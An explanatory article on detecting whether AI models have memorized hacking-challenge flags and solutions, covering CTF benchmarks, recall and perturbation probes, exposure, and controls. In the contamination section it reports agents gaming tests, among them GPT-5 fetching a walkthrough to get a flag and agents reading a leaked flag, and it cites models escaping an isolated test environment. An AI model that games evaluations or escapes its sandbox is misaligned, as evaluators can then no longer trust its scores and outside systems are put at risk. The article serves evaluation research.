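# Testing whether AI models have memorized the solutions to hacking challenges

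## What can be memorized from a published hacking challenge

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security puzzle that players solve by recovering a secret string, called the flag, hidden in a program, a file or a server. Flags follow a fixed format, such as picoCTF{...} on the practice platform picoCTF or HTB{...} at events run by the company Hack The Box, so that players recognize one when they find it. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces the competitions to the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993. Most challenges fall into a few categories, including cryptography, web security, forensics, exploiting memory errors, and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code).

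Researchers now use hacking challenges to measure how well AI models can hack, and governments and AI developers treat the scores as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. But many of the challenges are on the web with their answers, and language models are trained on text from the web. A model that produces the right flag may have memorized it from its training data instead of solving the challenge.

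### Why a matching flag counts as a solve

A language model on its own only produces text, so to attempt a CTF it needs software that runs its commands on a computer and returns the output. A model set up this way is called an agent. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the agent reads its memory, which holds the task prompt and the last few steps, and writes a response containing a command. The framework runs the command on an isolated Linux machine and adds the output to the agent's memory. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps (15 in the main experiments). The ordered record of messages, commands and outputs is called the transcript.

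A grading program then compares the submitted string with the stored flag. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This rule assumes that the flag is too odd to hit by accident and that the organizer has put it where only a successful attack can reach it. In Cybench's task MOTP, a website with a one-time-password check, the agent receives a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in it, while the real flag is on the server that the agent has to attack. Having the real flag is then good evidence of a break-in. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the unambiguous, machine-checkable answer among the reasons why CTFs became a standard test, since nobody has to read the transcript to assign a score.

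Once a challenge's flag has been published, we can no longer assume that an agent that submits the correct flag has solved the challenge. Scoring compares the submitted string with the correct flag, so an agent that sends the flag in its first message without running a command gets the same score of 1 as an agent that broke the login.

After a competition, players normally post write-ups, which explain how they solved a challenge and often include the solving script and the flag. Organizers encourage this because people learn from the write-ups. Hack The Box gave a PlayStation 5 for the best write-up of its 2024 event Cyber Apocalypse and made all the entries public. When such pages enter a model's training data, they cause contamination, which is the presence of a test's tasks or answers in that data. Benkraouda and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models train on more of the web.

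### The public sets

Four collections recur in the studies of memorization.

InterCode-CTF is the oldest and easiest of these benchmarks. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues introduced it in *InterCode* (2023), taking 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. Each task has an instruction, some files and a hidden flag, and the agent works in a Linux shell. According to Zhang and colleagues, the people who assembled the set solved a task in 3.5 minutes on average. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) leaves out a few tasks as unsolvable, so a score on this set may be out of fewer than 100 tasks.

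NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's yearly student-run competition. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and kept those they could confirm still ran and were solvable. Cryptography (52) and reverse engineering (51) make up about half. Each challenge has a small data file that lists its name, its description, the files the model may see, and the flag, which the testing software withholds from the model.

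Cybench is harder and smaller, with 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues rate each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They also wrote a solution script for each task and run it automatically to check that the task is still solvable. Testers who alter a challenge can use such a script, called a reference solution, to show that they have not broken it. Choosing recent competitions helped guard against contamination, because nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of all but one of the eight models in the original experiments. But models whose training data run past the spring of 2024 could have been trained on all 40 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also scored candidate competitions partly on how detailed and complete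 their write-ups were, so competitions with good published solutions were more likely to be included.

Readers can confuse two sets of Hack The Box tasks. Seventeen of Cybench's forty tasks come from Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2024. Some studies also use a separate collection of Hack The Box challenges as a benchmark. For example, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses one alongside InterCode-CTF and Cybench.

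### Four things a model may have stored: the case of Dynastic

One of the seventeen is a beginner's cryptography challenge called Dynastic. The player receives source.py, an encryption program, and output.txt, which contains what the program printed when the organizers ran it on the flag. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) prints the program as its example of a simple CTF, and a player's write-up, *HTB Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, also reproduces it.

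The program numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and counts positions in the message from 0. It adds each letter's position to its number and wraps round after Z. If m is the number of the original letter at position i, the encrypted letter c is

c = (m + i) mod 26.

For example, FLAG becomes FMCJ. F is at position 0 and stays F, L moves one place to M, A moves two to C, and G moves three to J. Decryption subtracts the position: m = (c − i) mod 26. Characters that are not letters stay unchanged but still use up a position, so A_A becomes A_C, not A_B. According to a note in output.txt, the player must wrap the decrypted text in the HTB{...} format before submitting it.

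A model trained on write-ups of Dynastic could have retained the flag itself, which it can submit without opening either file. It could have retained the solving script, a loop that subtracts the position from each letter, along with its constants (an alphabet of 26 and a count that starts at 0 and rises by 1) and perhaps the encrypted text. It could also have retained the sequence of steps. *Dynastic*, a write-up from another Hack The Box event that reused the challenge, lists them as reading source.py, seeing that each letter shifts by its index, reversing the shift and adding the wrapper. Or the model may have learned only the general technique. A cipher that shifts every letter by its position is a Trithemius cipher, a relative of the Caesar cipher, and anyone who has studied classical ciphers can undo it.

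These four kinds of content react differently when a tester alters the challenge.

| What the model has stored | New flag, same program | New constant, same flag | New cipher, same flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag string | Useless | Still scores | Still scores |
| The solving script with its constants | Works on the new encrypted text | Prints nonsense until the agent corrects the constant | Useless |
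| The sequence of steps | Works | Works | Only the vaguest steps survive, such as "read the code and reverse it" |
| The general technique | Works | Works | Useless |

If a tester encrypts a new flag with the old program, a memorized flag no longer works, but almost everything else a model could have memorized about the challenge still does. The original flag is called a stale flag if an agent submits it after the change. A script that contains the old encrypted text would also print the stale flag, but fixing the script takes only a one-line change.

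Suppose the tester keeps the flag but starts the count at 5 instead of 0. FLAG becomes KRHO, and the published script, which still subtracts 0, 1, 2 and 3, turns this into KQFL. An agent that reads the new program will see the 5 and correct for it, while an agent that reproduces the script from memory will not, at least until it looks at the output. But the text under the cipher has not changed, so a memorized flag is still accepted as correct. If the tester switches to a different cipher, such as RSA, the public-key system behind another Cybench task, the old script and technique no longer work, but the old flag still matches. To make both the memorized script and the memorized flag fail, a tester has to change the encryption and the flag.

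For most purposes, a tester need not worry that a model knows the technique, since a human expert knows it too. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) offer a usable criterion in *Benchmark Contamination*: prior access becomes contamination when it lets the system reach the score by some means other than the capability the score is supposed to show. Recalling a stored flag or copying out a whole script is clearly contamination by this criterion. Remembered steps are harder to classify, because an agent that follows them still does real work with real files and only skips discovering them.

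How much an agent gains from remembering the solution steps depends on the challenge. In Dynastic, they take a minute to discover. In Robust CBC, a Cybench task that went unsolved for almost 25 hours, a solver has to see that truncated message pairs can be combined and exploited through a length-extension attack, a way of appending data to an authenticated message. A write-up can explain this in a paragraph. An agent that remembers the steps of a hard challenge may therefore have skipped most of the difficulty, even if the flag, names and constants are all new.

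Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping a test set private gives no protection when its source material is already public, and they name cybersecurity among the fields where this problem is widespread. Players had posted solutions to Dynastic before Cybench existed, so keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented models from memorizing them.

### Other routes to the same string

Recall from training data is only one way an agent can submit a correct flag without solving the challenge. In a November 2025 post, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguished training-data contamination from solution contamination. Training-data contamination happens before the test, when benchmark material gets into the model's training data. Solution contamination happens during the test, when an agent reaches information it was not meant to have, and it can affect even a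 benchmark written after the model's release. Angulo and colleagues describe the difference as one of direction, since in solution contamination the model reaches the data rather than the data reaching the model. Solution contamination is therefore a property of a particular run, so a benchmark's publishers cannot rule it out for its users.

An agent with internet access can look the flag up. CAISI describes a Cybench run in which GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough with a command-line tool, searched the text for "HTB" and submitted the string it found. Disconnecting the agent from the internet is the main remedy, but it is not certain to work. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models being tested on a cyber benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside infrastructure. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

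The flag may also be in the environment's own files. CAISI accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and agents found it there. Network isolation does not prevent this, so the tester has to remove the flag from the files.

Many flags are readable phrases, so a model could also guess one, though this is less likely to work. The flag for Dynastic is a sentence about the challenge's cipher, so a solver who had half of it could guess some of the rest. In CAISI's logs, agents often tried to build Cybench flags from words and hints in the prompt, but never succeeded.

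The remaining way to get the flag is to work it out, which is what the test is meant to measure, but even this can look suspicious. Milner and colleagues classify flags by where they came from. They call a solve genuine when the flag appears in the target's output after a visible attack, and they call a flag "derived" when the model computed it in its own reasoning, with no command output to back it up. An agent can solve Dynastic in this second way by printing output.txt, doing the subtraction in its reasoning and submitting the answer. The flag then appears in the model's text before any tool has printed it, as a recalled flag would, so a reader has to look for the intermediate letters to tell the two apart. Transcript studies are needed to determine how often recalled flags occur in real runs.

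### Two families of probe

Transcripts are slow to read and sometimes ambiguous, so most studies manipulate the test. They do it in two ways.

In a recall probe, the tester gives the model a challenge's name or description and asks for the flag or the solution, but withholds the files, the target and the tools. For Dynastic, the model gets neither source.py nor output.txt. Since it has nothing to decrypt and cannot search the web or read stray files, it can produce a correct flag only from memory or by a very lucky guess.

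A perturbation probe changes part of a challenge and compares the agent's score on the new version with its score on the original. The change should affect only surface details, such as a flag, name or address, that can vary without altering the method of solution. Honarvar and colleagues, for instance, rewrite Python challenges with semantics-preserving changes, which leave the program's behavior the same, and then run the reference solution to confirm that the new version can still be solved. A lower score on the new version shows that the agent was relying on something the change removed, but only if the two versions are equally hard.

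Benkraouda and colleagues use a recall probe, which asks the bare model for flags, and a perturbation probe, which reruns the agent on renamed or paraphrased challenges. The two probes can give different results without contradicting each other. A model might recite Dynastic's flag on request and also decrypt a fresh message correctly. The recall probe would then detect a stored answer, while the perturbation probe would show no drop in the score.

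## Asking for the flag or the solution without giving the challenge

A recall probe is easy to run. The tester needs only a text that identifies a challenge, a question about its flag or solution, and the true answer to check the reply against, not an isolated machine or a working copy of the target. Interpreting the replies is harder, because a model may guess the correct answer or answer wrongly despite having memorized the flag.

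### How a flag probe works

For Dynastic, the prompt could give the title, the competition (Cyber Apocalypse 2024), the category and the organizers' description, then ask for the flag in the HTB{...} format. Each of these details can help the model recall the answer, but it can also reveal part of it. Organizers often reuse words from the title in the flag. In an easy cryptography challenge, the description may even contain the encrypted text, which a model can decrypt without remembering anything. The tester has to remove that text or drop the challenge.

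The flag also has to be one that the model could have seen. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), which describes 658 challenges for training agents, distinguishes fixed flags from flags generated at runtime and stored in a file such as /flag. No write-up can contain a flag that did not exist until the run began. If a model fails to recall such a flag, we learn nothing about contamination, because it may still have memorized how to solve the challenge.

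The tester then decides how many answers to draw. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each one at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. If it produces the flag with probability p in a single answer, the chance of seeing the flag at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

a formula that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use to work out how many attempts an extraction would take. A flag with p = 5% will usually be missing from a single answer. Twenty answers catch it 64% of the time, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The tester can instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so one answer per challenge is enough. But greedy decoding never reveals a flag that is only the model's second choice. More answers also mean more guesses,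 so any control challenges must get the same number.

Finally, the tester scores the answers by exact match, which requires the whole flag, or by partial match, which requires only a piece of it. Partial matching catches flags that the model remembers imperfectly, but it also counts lucky guesses.

### The flag-recall experiment in Reveree

Benkraouda and colleagues asked models for the flags to 88 reverse-engineering challenges, giving them only each challenge's description. They also gave the same challenges to agents. Of the 88, 27 come from picoCTF, by way of InterCode-CTF, and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. The researchers counted an answer as a partial match if it shared at least four consecutive characters with the true flag.

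The table adds the counts that fit the reported percentages, with exact 95% intervals (Clopper–Pearson) for the range of underlying rates compatible with each count. Codex is a code-specialized model from the GPT-5 family.

| Challenges | Model | Match | Reported rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Opus 4.7 | Exact | 7.4% | 2 of 27 | 0.9–24.3% |
| picoCTF | Opus 4.7 | Partial | 25.9% | 7 of 27 | 11.1–46.3% |
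| picoCTF | GPT-5 | Exact | 0% | 0 of 27 | 0–12.8% |
| picoCTF | GPT-5 | Partial | 25.9% | 7 of 27 | 11.1–46.3% |
| picoCTF | Codex | Exact | 0% | 0 of 27 | 0–12.8% |
| picoCTF | Codex | Partial | 18.5% | 5 of 27 | 6.3–38.1% |
| NYU CTF Bench | All models | Exact | 0% | 0 of 61 | 0–5.9% |
| NYU CTF Bench | Highest of any model | Partial | 3.3% | 2 of 61 | 0.4–11.3% |

An exact match also satisfies the partial rule, so the seven partial matches for Opus 4.7 presumably include its two exact ones.

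Opus 4.7 produced two complete flags without the files, which is good evidence that it had memorized them. The counts are too small to support much more. GPT-5 gave no exact flag, but its true rate on challenges like these could be as high as 12.8%, so we can't conclude that Opus 4.7 has memorized more flags than GPT-5.

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that models have memorized picoCTF more than NYU CTF Bench. This conclusion depends mostly on the partial matches, and on whether they come from memory. The exact matches alone don't establish it, because if two recalled flags were equally likely to come from any of the 88 challenges, both would come from the 27 picoCTF ones about 9% of the time. The difference is much clearer in the partial matches. GPT-5 had partial matches on 7 of the 27 picoCTF challenges and 2 of the 61 from NYU CTF Bench, and a split at least that uneven would arise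 by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

The conclusion is still plausible. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), which looks for memorized values in chemistry benchmarks, cites earlier findings that memorization grows with model size, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and prompt length. Beginners' challenges with many published solutions probably have more copies online than the harder CSAW ones.

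The recalled flags could account for only a small part of the models' scores. With the files, tools and standard prompt, Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges (92.6%). If it had submitted the two flags it could recite from memory, 23 solves would remain. This calculation assumes the probe found every flag the model knows, but a probe can miss some. It also leaves out remembered solution steps.

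Milner and colleagues criticize contamination detectors for relying on statistics about a whole benchmark without determining whether an individual solve was contaminated. A flag probe is more specific because it identifies which challenges' flags a model can produce. Determining whether the agent used that knowledge in a given run requires examining the run's transcript.

### What a four-character match is worth

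If the scorer counts the flag's fixed wrapper, every answer in the correct format is a partial match, because "picoCTF{" alone has eight characters. Benkraouda and colleagues do not say whether they removed the wrapper, how they worded the prompt, or how many answers they drew per challenge. When Cooper and colleagues told a model to repeat passages they gave it, it reproduced passages from its training data and passages it had never seen at the same rate. Likewise, if the tester puts the wrapper in the prompt, a model that repeats it has given no evidence of memorization.

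The partial rates are far below 100%, so either the scorers left the wrapper out or the models mostly declined to offer a flag. In the second case, a model with no memory of picoCTF could have scored 25.9% by declining 20 times and making up a correctly formatted flag 7 times. The NYU CTF Bench result makes this less likely, because those flags also have a wrapper, and made-up flags in the right format would have matched there too unless the models declined more often. The scorers probably did exclude the wrapper, but the paper should say so explicitly.

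Random coincidence explains almost none of the partial matches. A 20-character string contains 17 runs of four consecutive characters, so two such strings have 17 × 17 = 289 pairs of runs that could match. If each character is chosen at random from 63 (capitals, small letters, digits and the underscore), a given pair matches with probability 1/63⁴, and the chance of at least one match is about 1 in 54,500. For hexadecimal strings, which use only 16 characters, the chance is about 0.4%. Even at that rate, we would expect about 0.1 partial matches in 27 challenges, but the models produced 5 or 7.

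But flags often contain words. For example, an invented challenge called Rusty Gate might have the flag picoCTF{ru5ty_g4t3_5e81}, where its author has swapped some letters for digits and added four random hexadecimal digits. A model that has never seen the challenge might guess picoCTF{rusty_gate}. Inside the braces, the guess and the flag share the four consecutive characters "ty_g", so the guess counts as a partial match. Without the letter swaps, all of "rusty_gate" would match.

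The ending is harder to guess than the phrase, because four hexadecimal digits allow 16⁴ = 65,536 possibilities and nothing in the title or description favors 5e81. A tester who scores the phrase and the ending separately can therefore tell a good guess from a memory. Separate scores would also help if the organizers gave each player a different ending. Write-ups would then contain the same phrase with different endings, and a model that had memorized them might produce the right phrase with another player's ending.

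To estimate how many partial matches come from guessing, a tester can compare each answer with the flags of other challenges in the same set. This catches stock fragments such as "the_" or "flag", but misses words guessed from a challenge's title, because those fit only that challenge. Results from mathematics suggest that this kind of comparison misses many guesses. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) gave seven models the first part of published problems and checked whether they completed the text. Comparing completions with the endings of other problems of similar length accounted for only 21% of the apparent recalls. Anand attributes most matches on short endings to problems whose own beginnings made the ending predictable.

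A better baseline uses the same challenge. In the simplest version, the tester applies the four-character rule to the title and description instead of a model's answer, and counts how many flags match. Anand recommends another version, which compares models from different developers. Anand counted a completion as specific to one model only if it closely matched the true ending and completions from other model families typically did not. This cut the rate from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

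For flags, this comparison works better on the phrase than on the ending. If several models answer "rusty_gate", they could all have guessed it from the challenge's title. But models that all give "5e81" have probably trained on the same write-up, so their agreement is not a reason to discount the match. GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 each had seven partial matches on picoCTF, but Benkraouda and colleagues don't list the matching challenges or the shared characters, so readers cannot make this check.

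A model is much less likely to produce an exact match by guessing. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis of its Cybench logs tried to guess a flag on at least one of the 40 tasks, and some did so in most of their attempts. None succeeded, even though these agents had the challenge files and therefore more information than a model in a recall probe. CAISI cautions that the analysis can miss cases, and guessing might work more often on picoCTF, where the challenges are easier. Still, the result supports the view that Opus 4.7 recalled its two complete flags from memory.

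It doesn't support the partial matches in the same way, because CAISI counted only complete flags. Applying the four-character rule to those failed guesses would directly estimate how often guessing produces a partial match.

### Controls that the model cannot have memorized

A recall rate means little without a control, and Cooper and colleagues argue that every claim of memorization needs one. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the controls, so about 24% of the apparent recall needed no memorization. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the controls. Flags are short, which raises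 the risk of false positives, although a random ending is far less predictable than ten tokens of encyclopedia prose.

A tester can build controls for a flag probe by inventing challenges. The tester writes a title, description and flag in the style of the competition, then runs the same probe on them. A model can't have memorized a challenge that didn't exist, so any match is a guess. Invented challenges also show how readily a model makes up a flag instead of declining. The tester's flags may be easier or harder to guess than the organizers', which weakens the comparison.

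Challenges from after the model's training cutoff avoid this problem, especially if they come from the same competition, because the same kind of people wrote the flags. In Anand's study, recent competition problems revealed a flaw in the test. When the models saw 80% of each problem, they completed the text of 6.2% of the AIME 2026 problems exactly, although the problems were newer than every model. Many problems in this contest end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can supply without having seen the problem before. The false matches disappeared when the models saw 60% of each problem or less.

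A recent event can include old challenges that the model may have seen. Hack The Box reused Dynastic at another event, so a tester who used the later event as a control would have included a challenge with published solutions. Cooper and colleagues had the same problem with books. Their control for *The Hunger Games* was a recent novel by the same author, but it quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they had to remove the quotations.

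Old and new challenges can differ in ways other than whether a model could have seen them in training. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, split a set of known software vulnerabilities by each model's training cutoff. Of the four models they single out as the most capable, three scored higher on the newer subset than on the full set, while DeepSeek-v3 scored slightly lower. They suspect that the older vulnerabilities were harder. When a test asks for the flag without giving the challenge, how easy the flag is to guess matters more than how hard the challenge is, so the old and new challenges should have similar titles and flag styles.

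Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a test. The tester gives every challenge a score for how readily the model produces its flag, such as the probability that the model assigns to it. If there are N controls, the p-value of a published flag is

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If there are 19 controls and none scores as high as the published flag, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. That is the lowest p-value possible with 19 controls, and reaching 1% takes at least 99. A single year's competition will rarely supply 99 new challenges in one category. A tester who runs the test separately on many published flags should also expect some false alarms, because the 5% applies to each flag.

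As another control, the tester can show the model the true flag among several decoys and ask which one appeared in the published challenge. This can detect a memory too weak for the model to produce the flag unaided, but the decoys have to look as natural as the original. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic knowledge, used such a quiz with four versions of each text. GPT-6 Luna gave the published original an average probability of 0.278, slightly above the 0.25 expected by chance. But when the researchers repeated the quiz with unpublished texts, the average was 0.276. The model slightly preferred unaltered wording even in texts it could not have memorized. Decoys for the Rusty Gate flag would look less natural than the original if they replaced "g4t3" with four random letters, but not if they changed only "5e81".

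### Exposure: ranking the true flag among its alternatives

For open-weight models, whose parameters are public, a tester doesn't have to wait for the model to write the flag. The tester can compute the probability that the model assigns to any string. Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, built a measure called exposure on this. They put a random secret into a model's training data, listed the other secrets that could have been drawn instead, and ranked them all by the probability that the trained model gave them. Then

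exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

For example, with Rusty Gate, the tester keeps the phrase fixed and varies the ending, which gives 65,536 (2¹⁶) candidates. The tester calculates the probability of each ending by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. An ending made of two tokens with probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, for instance, has a probability of 1/32. The tester then sorts the candidates from most to least probable to find the rank of the true ending.

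| Rank of the true ending | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 − 0 | 16 |
| 64 | 16 − 6 | 10 |
| 32,768 | 16 − 15 | 1 |
| 65,536 | 16 − 16 | 0 |

*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) points out that a model with no memory of the flag will on average rank it near the middle, where exposure is about 1. If all 65,536 endings are equally plausible beforehand, the true one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ranking in the top 64, where exposure is at least 10. An exposure of 10 is therefore strong evidence of memorization, even though the model ranks 63 other endings higher.

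This reasoning depends on which candidates the true flag is ranked against. Carlini and colleagues drew their secrets at random, so a model that had not been trained on the true one would favor it only by chance. Published flags are partly made of words, and if the candidates have random strings in place of those words, the true flag will rank near the top because it looks like English. The ranking is fair only for the random part of a flag, and a flag without a random part has no obvious set of alternatives.

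Exposure can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. If the flag's real ending had eight hexadecimal digits, there would be more than four billion candidates, too many to score in practice. A tester could instead rank the true flag among 1,023 random decoys, but with only 1,024 candidates, exposure could be at most 10. Exposure values are therefore comparable only if their candidate sets are similar.

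A flag can have high exposure even if the model would never write it. The model may give a higher probability to ending the flag after the phrase, or to writing something else. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants secret codes in training samples, measures recovery separately because greedy decoding may not produce even the top-ranked code. Exposure is therefore better evidence that a flag was in the training data than that an agent would benefit from it. Testers usually can't measure exposure for closed models like those in Reveree, because they need the model's probabilities for strings they choose themselves.

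### Asking for the steps

A flag probe doesn't detect a model that has memorized how to solve a challenge but not its flag. A step probe gives the model the title and description, again without the files, and asks how to solve the challenge. The answers are harder to score than flags, because a capable model can often say something correct about a challenge it has never seen.

*Molecular Déjà Vu* describes the same difficulty in chemistry. A competent chemist can roughly estimate how well a small molecule dissolves in water without having seen the published measurement, so a rough estimate is weak evidence of memory. Naming the standard technique for a hacking challenge's category is similarly weak evidence. An answer becomes better evidence as its details become more arbitrary. The table grades four possible answers about an invented challenge in which the player takes control of a program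 by overflowing its input buffer.

| Kind of detail | What the model answers | Could a skilled player guess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Send too much input and overwrite the return address | Yes, from the category |
| Choice of target | Return to an unused function that prints the flag | Often |
| Conventional value | The return address starts 72 bytes into the input | Sometimes |
| Arbitrary value | The function is called lift_bar_2 and sits at address 0x401a36 | Hardly ever |

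An experienced player might try 72 bytes first without having seen the challenge, because on a common type of 64-bit system, a 64-byte buffer followed by an 8-byte saved value gives exactly this distance. Similarly, a model that mentions source.py and output.txt in connection with Dynastic may only know the usual file names for cryptography challenges. Dynastic is a poor subject for a step probe, since anyone would assume its alphabet of 26 and its count from 0. Robust CBC is a better subject, because a cryptographer who knew only the title might propose a length-extension attack but would have little reason to mention truncated message pairs.

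Researchers have hardly tried this on hacking challenges. Benkraouda and colleagues ask models for flags but not for solutions. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) questions models without giving them a challenge to solve, but its multiple-choice questions cover general knowledge for CTF contests, so a good score shows only that a model knows the techniques.

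The closest work is on code repair. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real past bugs in public software projects. As with CTFs, the problems and their solutions were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) follows up with a step probe on the same benchmark. Human experts split each bug report into small units of meaning and put them in order from broad to specific. The model first sees only the problem's identifier and a few units, and further units follow round by round. It never sees the project's files, the published fix or the tests. The researchers then grade what the model has recalled:

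- no valid recall, where the model shows no effective memory of the particular problem
- file or symbol recall, where it names the affected files or functions
- repair-logic recall, where it gives the central idea of the fix
- patch or test recall, where it reproduces changed lines of code or details of the tests.

Releasing information gradually is the most useful idea here. A model that names the right function only in the last round might have inferred the name from the bug report, but it can't have done so if it named the function after seeing only an identifier.

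For a hacking challenge, the tester could start with the competition and title, then add the category, then the description one sentence at a time. In each round, the tester would record which details of the published solution the model gives for the first time. The tester has to exclude any detail already in the prompt, for the same reason that the wrapper is excluded in a flag probe.

The grades need some adjustment because naming a solution's central idea may be strong evidence of memorization in one challenge and weak evidence in another. Many hacking techniques follow almost directly from the description. To set the standard, a tester could give the same prompt to experienced players who haven't seen the challenge and note which details they guess. The tester could also run the probe on new challenges by the same organizers. If the model describes the new solutions about as accurately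 as the old ones, its answers to the old challenges probably come from general skill.

### Why a model may know the answer and not give it

A low recall rate is weaker evidence against memorization than a high one is for it. Cooper and colleagues give no upper limit on how many memorized texts their test misses, and they make no claim about a text that fails it. A model can fail a recall probe on a challenge in its training data for several reasons.

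A cautious model may refuse or reply that it doesn't know, because a request for a flag can look like cheating or like help with an attack. Counting refusals as failures lowers the measured recall rate. If a model declines 17 of 27 questions and gives the complete flag in 2 of the other 10, its recall rate is 7.4% of all questions but 20% of those it answered. The tester should report both rates, because neither is clearly right. Excluding refusals could overstate recall, for example, if the model declines exactly when it hasn't memorized the flag.

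The prompt may also be too weak to draw out a solution the model has memorized. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes prompting ChatGPT to continue passages from the internet. By this method it appeared to have memorized about 50 times less than other models, partly because it often refused or asked what the user wanted. The researchers then told it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it began to produce other text instead, including more memorized material than any other model in the comparison had produced. This is a reason to try several prompts when testing on CTFs, including one that imitates the opening of a write-up for the model to continue. The control challenges need the same prompts, because a more insistent prompt also draws out more guesses.

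Later training can hide memorization without removing its benefit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained models on benchmark questions with worked answers, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. All ten detection methods they tested became worse at telling which questions the model had trained on. But a contaminated model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still averaged 45.6% on six benchmarks after reinforcement learning on clean data, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen the questions. Most of the detection methods examine probabilities rather than asking for the answer, so the result may not fully apply to flag probes.

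Anand found something similar in a test that does ask for the text. Earlier researchers had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark exactly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, made by training that model further, completed only 2.6% under the same conditions. Anand says this is consistent with a hidden memory but doesn't prove one, since the further training might have erased it. Leading models also go through a lot of training after the stage that uses web text, so the near-zero exact recall of GPT-5 and Codex doesn't rule out a hidden memory either.

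A model can memorize text too weakly to reproduce it when asked. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. An agent on a CTF gets only one or a few attempts, so a flag that takes thousands of tries to extract won't raise its score. Failing to detect such a flag is therefore fairly harmless when judging a benchmark.

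It is no longer harmless if the challenge files make the memory easier to retrieve. Models reproduce memorized text more readily when they are given more of the original context, and an agent in a full run gets far more context than a recall probe gives it. The agent reads the program, including its variable names and comments, and a write-up may have reproduced that program just above the flag. A model that can't recall Dynastic's flag from the title might recall it after reading source.py.

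A tester can check for this by adding files that do not make the challenge solvable. For Dynastic, the tester could give the model source.py without output.txt and ask for the flag. source.py shows how to decrypt the message, but the model would not have the encrypted message. If it gave the complete flag, it would almost certainly have memorized it. Comparing the result with the title-only result would show how much the file had helped.

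## What a fall in score after a change can show

In a perturbation probe, a lower score after the change may mean that the agent can no longer rely on a memorized solution. But the score may also have fallen because the changed versions are harder or because the agent had an unlucky run.

### The three parts of a fall

If F is the share of challenges solved before the change minus the share solved after it, then

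F = M + D + E.

M is the help from memory that the change took away, D is the effect of any change in difficulty, and E is noise. The tester wants to know M but observes only F, the fall in score. If the new versions are easier, D is negative and offsets part of M.

M measures only the help from memory that this change removes. For instance, giving Dynastic a new flag removes almost none of that help if the model remembers the solving script. A small M therefore doesn't mean that memory contributed little to the original score.

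A score can fall by chance, because an agent can solve a challenge in one run and fail it in the next. Testers can add to the problem by trying several kinds of change and reporting the one with the largest fall. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring anything, then reporting the scores from before and after the change with intervals. They treat a fall within chance variation as no evidence of memorization, and a larger fall as evidence but not proof, because it could still come from D.

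### How the design began in mathematics

Researchers developed these probes on school mathematics before anyone applied them to hacking. GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that this was partly due to memorization.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this with 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. Much of the work went into keeping D small. The researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the result in three ways:

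- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

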